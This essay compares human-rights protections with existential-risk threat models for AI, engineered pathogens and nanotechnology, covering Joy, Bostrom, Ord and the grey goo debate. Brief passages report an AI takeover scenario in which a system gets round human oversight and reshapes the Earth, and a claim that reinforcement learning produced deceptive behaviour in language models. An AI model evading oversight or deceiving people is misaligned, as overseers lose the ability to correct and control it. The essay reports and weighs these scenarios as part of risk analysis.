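# Human Rights and Existential Risk as Two Ways of Protecting People from Advanced Technologies

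## Human rights, threat models and existential risk

People who want protection from artificial intelligence, robots, nanotechnology or engineered organisms usually argue for it in one of two ways. Some extend human rights, specifying the duties owed to each person and who holds them. Others begin from threat models, which describe how a technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and judge a safeguard by how much it reduces that danger. These technologies include genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about in 2000.

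An engineered virus can illustrate the difference. Around the turn of the century, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect people, but in *Existential Risks* the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Suppose a laboratory made that change to smallpox and the virus escaped.

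In the version of the escape that endangers humanity, the virus has a long latency, so carriers cross borders before they feel ill. It kills most of the people it infects and spreads faster than vaccines can be developed. Power, food supplies and policing fail as workers die or stay at home. The relevant questions are how likely this is, how close it could come to killing everyone, and which rules on research would make it less likely.

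The same escape is also a wrong to particular people. A technician catches the virus, then her children do, then the people in the next street, who never agreed to live beside the laboratory. The company skipped a containment check, and the ministry that licensed it never sent an inspector. Both owed these people protection and failed them, and the survivors can take them to court. All of this would be true even if the outbreak stopped at eleven deaths.

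### The parts of a right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains the basic logic of the second description, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld worked out in the early twentieth century. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. This claim is a right because B owes the duty to A. An employer who withholds wages, for example, breaks a rule and also wrongs the employee, who can complain in her own name. A right therefore has a holder, a content (what the holder can demand) and a duty-bearer. Human rights law adds a remedy by allowing a court or other body to order the duty-bearer to put things right.

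A South African case from 2000 has all four elements of a right. About 900 people, including Irene Grootboom, had occupied vacant land while they waited for low-cost state housing, and were evicted from their homes there. They were the holders of the right, access to adequate housing was its content, and the state was the duty-bearer. The Constitutional Court provided the remedy by ordering the government to devise, fund and carry out measures to help people in desperate need.

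The court found that the state had a negative obligation not to interfere with people's access to housing, and a positive obligation to create the conditions in which they could get it. Philosophers make the same distinction between negative rights, which entitle the holder to non-interference, and positive rights, which entitle the holder to some good or service. The distinction is less firm than it seems. A right against assault is a standard example of a negative right, but enforcing it takes police and courts, which may cost more than a welfare system. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Legal Duties* notes that free speech needs a working judiciary, and that the right to health has a negative side, since some governments block medical supplies to groups they dislike. So although a right not to die of an engineered virus sounds negative, it would need inspectors and a budget.

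In the Grootboom case the duty fell on the state. Human rights law nearly always puts it there, for historical reasons. The declarations of the revolutionary era, Virginia's in 1776 and France's in 1789, limited what a government could do to the people under it. For another century and a half those limits remained a domestic matter, and other states had no standing to interfere when a government persecuted its own people, even to the point of genocide. The crimes of Nazi Germany discredited that arrangement, and on 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration was not binding, and the two treaties that turned it into law, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, came into force only in 1976. The drafters mainly had in mind the power of a government with police, prisons and an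 army.

Lawyers have since divided the state's human rights obligations into three kinds. The University of Michigan's history of human rights standards describes a consensus that states must respect, protect and fulfil rights. Respecting the right to life means that the police do not deliberately kill a suspect to stop him escaping. Protecting it means that the state criminalises and investigates attempted murder. Fulfilling it includes working to reduce child mortality.

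The duty to protect matters most for new technologies, because private firms build so many of them. It has also grown over time. For many years lawyers did not regard domestic violence as a human rights violation, because the state did not commit it. They now hold that a government fails in its own duty if it knows of such violence, or could have known, and does nothing.

Companies have weaker human rights obligations than states. The framework that the UN Human Rights Council unanimously welcomed gives states a duty to protect people from abuses by business. It gives businesses a "responsibility" to respect rights, which they meet through due diligence. Its third pillar is better access to remedies for victims.

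The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* lists universality and high priority among the defining features of human rights. To describe how much weight rights carry against other goals, it quotes the philosopher James Griffin's formula that they are "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant". A government may suspend freedom of movement during a wildfire, for example, but the ban on torture has no exceptions, even to prevent an imminent attack.

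### The parts of a threat model

Modern thinking about human extinction began in the same post-war years. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace it to scientists alarmed by their own work. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Human extinction became a dedicated field of research only in the 2000s.

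A threat model has a source, a pathway from the source to the harm, a probability and a severity, but no claimant. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes the scenario most often discussed for artificial intelligence. The source is a system with superhuman planning ability and the autonomy to act on its plans. The pathway begins when developers build it with goals that do not fully match human ones. The system treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets round it, then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own ends, and people die because its goals give no weight to their survival. The severity is extinction. Experts disagree about the probability. Many leading technologists signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely.

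Writing out the steps lets a sceptic challenge specific ones. Pandemics have killed huge numbers of people, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible pathway from a natural pandemic alone to extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and then kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The dispute over nuclear war is about how much smoke burning cities would produce. That smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. One group of modellers estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Another group expects a milder outcome because it thinks less soot would form and spread.

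Some risk estimates rest on much better evidence than others. Astronomers have plotted the paths of 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, which supports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. No comparable data exist for future AI systems. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that the relevant probability is the degree of belief a reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In his example, a cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether it has a hungry lion in it, even if it turns out to be empty.

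Bostrom adds that a reassuring expert estimate can be wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis has a fatal flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the disaster given the flaw, then the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are guesses, and someone could make the same argument against almost any reassuring estimate. Bostrom also says that the usual estimates of total existential risk this century, 10 to 20 per cent, rely heavily on subjective judgment.

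### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 using a grid that classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers risks that threaten either the premature extinction of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The 2002 grid already counted humanity's successors among those a global risk affects, and the 2013 version made this explicit with a scope that covers all or nearly all future generations.

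Extinction is only one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, for example because a stable world government blocks further technical change forever. Bostrom defines technological maturity as productivity and control over nature close to the greatest feasible. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

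These categories do not rank events by how severely they violate human rights. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover. He calls such events extremely horrible and notes that they could well be terminal for persecuted groups. A human rights lawyer would count them among the worst things that can happen, but they fall outside Bostrom's category of existential risk. Conversely, a peaceful world that stayed permanently at today's level of technology might violate nobody's rights, but Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe. He also does not use "humanity" to mean the human species, and would accept descendants who had changed themselves beyond recognition, depending on what they had become.

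Not everyone follows this usage. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that writers more often mean extinction alone. The related term "global catastrophic risk" covers serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers, and has no agreed threshold. One proposal is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage; another is the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza, which came nowhere near being an existential catastrophe, killed somewhere between 17 and 100 million people, at most about 5 per cent of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

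### Expected harm

To compare a likely small disaster with an unlikely vast one, analysts multiply. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome times its size.

One laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that would kill 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. Another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a leak that would kill all eight billion people on Earth, or 8,000 expected deaths. If making either one safe costs the same, spending the money on the second prevents 800 times as many expected deaths, although its accident is 10,000 times less likely. The people in danger from the first laboratory may find it hard to accept that the second takes priority, since each of them faces a far greater risk of dying, but they have no ground for complaint if only expected deaths count.

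The gap becomes far wider when future people are counted. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the reverse, because only the second war would end human history, which may have barely begun.

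Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, that gives 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is then worth a hundred million lives. Such calculations lead him to a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism, "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not treat the rule as absolute, since there are other moral ends.

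The result depends on his assumptions that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. If we drop the last assumption and count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives.

### Existential needs and four questions

An existential need is something a person, or humanity as a whole, cannot survive without, whether or not anyone owes it to them. Examples include breathable air and enough sunlight to grow crops. Some philosophers ground human rights in basic needs, but a need can be in danger when nobody has done wrong. An asteroid heading for Earth, for example, threatens everyone's survival, but it involves a right only if someone, most plausibly a government, has a duty to try to deflect it.

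Four questions help clarify an argument for protection: whom would it protect, against what, who must act, and what happens if protection fails? The answers for the escaped virus are as follows.

| | As a wrong to particular people | As a danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would it protect? | The technician, her children, the neighbours, and every other person within the virus's reach | Humanity as a whole and, for Bostrom, generations not yet born |
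| Against what? | Deaths that the company and the ministry had a duty to prevent | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery |
| Who must act? | The state first, then the company | Whoever can lower the probability |
| What happens if protection fails? | Courts can order investigation, compensation and reform | No one can repair the loss |

The two approaches differ most in the last row. Human rights law has improved largely through failure. Someone suffers a violation, a court rules on it, and the next person has better protection. That process can continue even after a very great disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on human rights imagines an asteroid strike that leaves New Zealand as the only state on Earth, and argues that human rights would still govern how New Zealanders treated a few stateless survivors in Iceland. If the asteroid killed everyone, no one would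 be left to hold a right or owe a duty.

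## Bill Joy's warning about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that had celebrated digital technology for most of a decade, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could drive humans to extinction, and that researchers should give up some of their work in these fields.

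Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage in it that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but thought Kaczynski's reasoning needed an answer. Kaczynski described two futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour, so everyone else survives only if the elite is kind.

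### Replication and cheap knowledge

Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could all copy themselves, so the harm from a single release could keep growing, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down a machine or a service. It could do far more damage in the physical world.

The other half of Joy's warning concerns who could cause the harm. Building a nuclear weapon took materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded. Biological and chemical weapons also tended to need large programmes. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) to require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that these technologies would give individuals a power that only states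 had held. Containing the knowledge would be hard because companies were developing it for sale and because, unlike uranium, it can be copied.

Joy feared a weapon that many people could make and that would then spread by itself. His argument depends on both properties. If only a government laboratory could make a dangerous replicator, the problem would resemble that of biological weapons, which states have at least tried to control by treaty. If many people could make a weapon that did not copy itself, each could do limited damage, as people with explosives already can.

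Joy saw a different danger in each field. In genetic engineering he feared a "White Plague", named after a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy thought an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release a similar disease.

Joy feared that nanotechnology could produce weapons that destroyed only one region, or killed only people with certain genes, so that an attacker could use them and survive. He also feared an accident in which tiny replicating machines consumed the living world, a scenario already known as "grey goo".

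Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for human-level intelligence. He thought it would be "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that made copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out when more efficient mammals arrived from the north. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human. Bostrom, who accepts that humanity's descendants might be unrecognisable, would not necessarily count that as a loss.

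In these three threat models, Joy vividly describes the sources of harm and its severity, but he says little about the steps from source to harm and gives no probability of his own for any of the three. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither estimate is specific to plague, grey goo or robots.

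### Giving up research

Joy considered two other remedies before settling on his own. Some people proposed settling space quickly, and he asked who would accept responsibility for the people left behind. Others proposed shields, including K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writing had introduced Joy to nanotechnology. Drexler suggested an artificial immune system that would find and destroy dangerous replicators across the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against engineered diseases and robots would be just as dangerous and would come too late.

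The only option Joy saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had concluded that these weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, an ethical code for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath, and engineers willing to blow the whistle.

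Joy wanted restraint early because he saw from the Manhattan Project how hard it is to stop work once it has begun. Its physicists started because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. According to Joy, they went ahead with the first test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world. About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so that risk equalled roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

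The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Joy also never specified which research should stop. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos criticised this in remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He said that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, and that Joy nevertheless wanted them to judge technologies that did not exist. The objection has some force against a ban on a whole field, but less against a ban on something specific, such as making smallpox deadlier, because people can see what is wrong with that without predicting the future of biology.

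### Rights in Joy's essay

Joy does not appeal to human rights. He comes closest when he remarks that if people used genetic engineering to turn themselves into several unequal species, they would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. Otherwise, he mentions interests that a lawyer would recognise as rights only as things his remedy would restrict. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies and computer networks, and Joy expects strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". He gives scientists a heavy personal responsibility, but does not describe it as a duty to identifiable people who could demand that they fulfil it. The geneticist George Church, who later dismissed the same scenarios, centred his own proposal on rights.

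In a footnote to the essay, Joy explains why ordinary legal remedies did not reassure him. He cites David Forrest, who had considered making nanotechnology developers pay for any harm they caused. No developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should begin developing the technology. Joy concluded that only government regulation was left, and he did not find that comforting.

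### The arithmetic of grey goo

The grey goo scenario goes back to Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would build things by moving molecules into place with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A molecular tape would carry the instructions. With the right tape, materials and energy, it could build a copy of itself.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the passage in which Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. He put the arms, the tape reader, the chemical processors and a simple computer at fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as fast as some bacteria divide in good conditions.

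In Drexler's example a single replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals. After 1,000 seconds there are two, after 2,000 seconds four, and after 3,000 seconds eight. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion replicators.

If the machines were made of carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh between one and two milligrams. By the 66th doubling, after about 18 hours, they would weigh more than a tonne, which agrees with Drexler's figure of less than a day. After about 38 hours they would outweigh the Earth, although the bottle would run out of chemicals long before that.

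The calculation assumes that someone can build an assembler. It also assumes a copying speed, although this matters less than it seems. If each copy took ten times as long, there would be only eight replicators after ten hours, but their total mass would still reach a tonne within eight days.

Reliability matters more, because if half of all copying attempts failed, ten hours would produce about two million replicators instead of 69 billion. If every machine wore out after making one copy, the number would never grow, since each would only replace itself. Exponential growth requires each machine to leave more than one working successor on average, even as conditions get worse.

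The most important assumption in the doubling calculation is that the machines are in a bottle that someone has filled with suitable chemicals and supplied with energy. Grey goo would require them to copy themselves outdoors, on soil, leaves and seawater, while competing with organisms that have been evolving for billions of years. Drexler did warn that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days, at least if nobody had prepared for them, but the calculation doesn't show whether a machine could survive in those conditions.

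### How the scenario changed

The first serious public challenge was to the assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, argued in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". He said that real fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too bulky for such a small space and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Their final exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News*, where Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced them as two of the field's biggest advocates.

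According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, Smalley now accepted that an assembler could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) to do precise chemistry. His new objection was that such chemistry needs water, which would greatly restrict what an assembler could make. Drexler said in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had found no scientist willing to endorse this argument. Both accounts come from Drexler's side, and nobody settled the dispute by building an assembler or proving that one could not exist.

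A year after the exchange began in earnest, grey goo lost much of its support for a different reason, when Drexler himself argued with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that manufacturers had no need for free-roaming replicators. Their 2004 paper on safe manufacturing proposed fixed factories full of nanoscale machinery, which could not move about, feed on nature or evolve. One factory could still build another, so output could grow exponentially, but the factories could not spread into the wild because they would need specially prepared materials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler said that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

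Phoenix and Drexler also doubted that a replicator could eat everything. The University of Toronto Magazine explained their point by comparing the chemistry of a dandelion with that of a lion. A machine designed to take one apart would lack the tools for the other, and giving it every tool would make it larger and harder to copy.

They thought that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, that building one deliberately would be very difficult, and that governments should ban anything of the kind. They worried more that countries would compete to make new weapons with nanotechnology. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from such problems.

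In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They dealt with grey goo in an annex because they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such self-replicating machines were possible. Their main safety concern was nanoparticles, which companies were already making. These can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and little was known about the effects of breathing them in. They recommended that regulators treat substances in nanoparticle form as new chemicals, that laboratories and factories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that nobody release them freely into the environment until more was known.

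This turned an argument about the biosphere into one about workplaces and products. A worker who inhales nanotubes has an employer with a duty to protect her and a regulator with a duty to check that it does. Nobody could make a similar claim about grey goo, at least until someone began building it. But grey goo made a far better story, and Michael Crichton wrote a thriller about nanobots. Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias", which Beard and Torres discuss in their history of the field. This bias makes exciting disasters seem plausible and dull ones seem too far-fetched to take seriously.

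As of 2026, grey goo has little credibility as a forecast. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would likely come within about 20 years, and Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described in 1986. This is a reason to give the scenario a low priority, though it does not prove the scenario impossible. Current concern about runaway replicators focuses on engineered organisms, including mirror bacteria.

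### Did Joy leave out society?

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision for seeing the technology coming but not the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who would shape it. They said futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first few were trivial. In their view, Joy had jumped this way from genetic engineering to a plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from a self-copying molecule to a robot species.

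The best evidence in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) was the record of earlier predictions. In 1940, a physicist expected uranium to heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts forecast about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and rival energy companies had all hindered the industry's growth. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then they met boycotts, lawsuits and protests. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up where it should not have been.

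They also questioned Joy's treatment of replication, arguing that nothing copies itself in isolation. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts can organise against it. Artificial replicators would be even weaker, because early versions would depend on laboratory conditions. People could therefore control them by controlling their surroundings.

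Brown and Duguid thought that exaggerating a danger could itself do harm. Thomas Malthus expected the world's population to grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold and food production kept up, but by then his forecast had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that people frightened by Joy's warning might come to regard civil liberties as a luxury.

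Joy's essay partly answers Brown and Duguid. They describe his remedy as scientists of good conscience refusing to do dangerous work, but he also called for ambitious institutions: treaties and inspections on an unprecedented scale. The forces that slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops acted on large companies, which need licences, investors and customers. A boycott would not have stopped the biologist in Herbert's novel. Brown and Duguid reply that scientists work in networks where colleagues watch one another, which is true of most laboratories but is little help against someone working alone.

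The historical record is also a limited guide, because nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Opposition to nuclear power grew partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which people survived to learn from. Brown and Duguid accepted the need for foresight. They hoped people would prove Joy wrong by listening to him and acting, and they called for new institutions as inventive as the technology. Their remaining disagreement with Joy is mostly about tone and how much time there is.

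Their remarks about robots have aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans, collectively answered zero. Machines in 2026 converse fluently and learn from enormous amounts of text. This shows that sceptics can mistake a technology's current limits for permanent ones, though it does not prove Joy right about a robot species.

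### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger but disagreed about how much of the technologies to give up. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he said he often defended Joy against critics who thought the technologies were impossible, and that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

He argued that abandoning a whole field would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. It would also be impractical. Nanotechnology is the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel, and competition gives every company and country a reason to carry on. A ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. The philosopher Max More had already called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the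 Future* (2000).

Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment, a rule the Foresight Institute had proposed. They could also adopt Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator must get its copying instructions from a secure central server. The operator can stop transmitting if something goes wrong. Phoenix and Drexler recommended a similar approach four years later. For nanotechnology, it looks better than Joy's approach because it removes the dangerous feature and keeps most of the benefits.

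Kurzweil acknowledged that broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, since organisms carry their own genetic instructions. A safety feature also doesn't stop someone who deliberately leaves it out. To deal with such people, he relied on regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he admitted would have to be balanced against "our cherished rights of privacy". His narrower ban therefore runs into the same conflict as Joy's broad one and, if anything, leaves more research to monitor because it permits more.

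Kurzweil was reassured by the response to computer viruses. People had feared that these would destroy computer networks, but antivirus defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something that could kill them. But programmers usually study a computer virus and send out a fix only after it has infected some machines. Infected computers can be wiped and restarted, whereas people die during the same delay if a disease spreads fast. A vaccine also takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

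Kurzweil's point about underground research also has a limit. Secret programmes do happen, as the Soviet one shows, but they lack the customers, open publication and private investment that he saw as driving progress. A ban that failed to stop all dangerous work might still slow it considerably. Whether the delay would be worth the treatments lost depends on the research, which is a good reason to prefer bans on specific kinds of research, even if one shares Joy's fears.

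### Plagues and robots after grey goo

The revision of the grey goo scenario weakens the argument that ties Joy's three dangers together, but it does not mean he was probably wrong about robots and genetic engineering. To threaten humanity, something that can replicate must also find materials and energy outside the laboratory and keep making working copies when people try to stop it. Whether it could do so has to be assessed separately for each technology.

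The first part is easy to answer for genetic engineering. Organisms already replicate outdoors, and a virus gets everything it needs from its host's cells, so nobody has to invent an assembler. The variety of natural chemicals also offers little protection, since a human pathogen only has to live on humans. The mousepox accident showed that researchers can make a virus deadlier without intending to. It remains hard to say how far an engineered disease could spread and whether it could kill everyone, and Phoenix and Drexler's work on factories does not address these questions.

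For robots, the answer depends on which of Joy's fears is at issue. A robot that builds copies of itself needs mines, chip factories and power stations, and for now people run all of these. The "small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species faces the same objection as the step from Drexler's bottle to the biosphere. Software is different because copying a program takes seconds and the computers to run it already exist. Neither of Kaczynski's futures involves replication. Even if every robot came from an ordinary factory, people could become dependent on machines they no longer understood, or lose their bargaining power to the machines' owners.

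## Toby Ord's list of existential risks and the critics of such lists

Bill Joy gave no probabilities of his own for plague, grey goo or robots. Twenty years later, in *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put figures on dangers like these. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. By this he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. His table divides the risk by cause:

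| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
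| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for more than half of the total. Nanotechnology, one of Joy's three main fears, has no row of its own. Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that it comes under "other human-made risks", together with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

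### How Ord reached his figures

Ord could use humanity's long survival as evidence about the risk from natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would have been about 37 per cent, so our survival would not be very surprising. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that this record puts natural risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument covers even undiscovered natural dangers, but it doesn't work for new technologies.

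Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and multiplied it by a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He reasoned that humans, rather than orangutans, are in charge of the planet because of their intelligence and cooperation, and that a more intelligent system would take this advantage away. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show why the chance of losing control should be 20 per cent rather than 2 or 60.

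Ord rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because someone might be trying to kill everyone. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only when killing helps them spread. A military programme or a murderous cult could instead design a pathogen to kill. Again, the argument supports a higher figure for engineered pandemics, but not specifically 1 in 30.

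Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If we apply that margin only to AI and treat the causes as independent, the total risk ranges from about 12 to 36 per cent. Aird thought even this margin was too narrow and suspected that some estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. He also could not tell which cases the AI row covers: a system that seizes power for its own ends, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, or one that faithfully serves a tyrant. Ord mainly discusses the first case, and a reader who thinks the figure leaves out the other two has reason to raise it.

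### What has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord declined to give new figures for the risks because he had rounded the old ones and none had moved far. He thought that climate risk had fallen. Countries were on course to emit less carbon than in the worst scenarios, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had probably been lower all along.

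Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last American–Russian arms treaty and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He saw no clear trend in pandemic risk. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but researchers had produced several vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years.

The picture for AI was also mixed. Companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord took some comfort that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and did not inherently pursue goals. That comfort has since weakened, and according to the summary of a later interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he discusses how reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, has produced goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour in such models.

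### Forecasts by panels

Groups of forecasters have generally given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds after months of arguing with one another.

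These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's. The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, whereas Ord's total includes collapses and dystopias that billions might survive. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers used a definition closer to Ord's, covering extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

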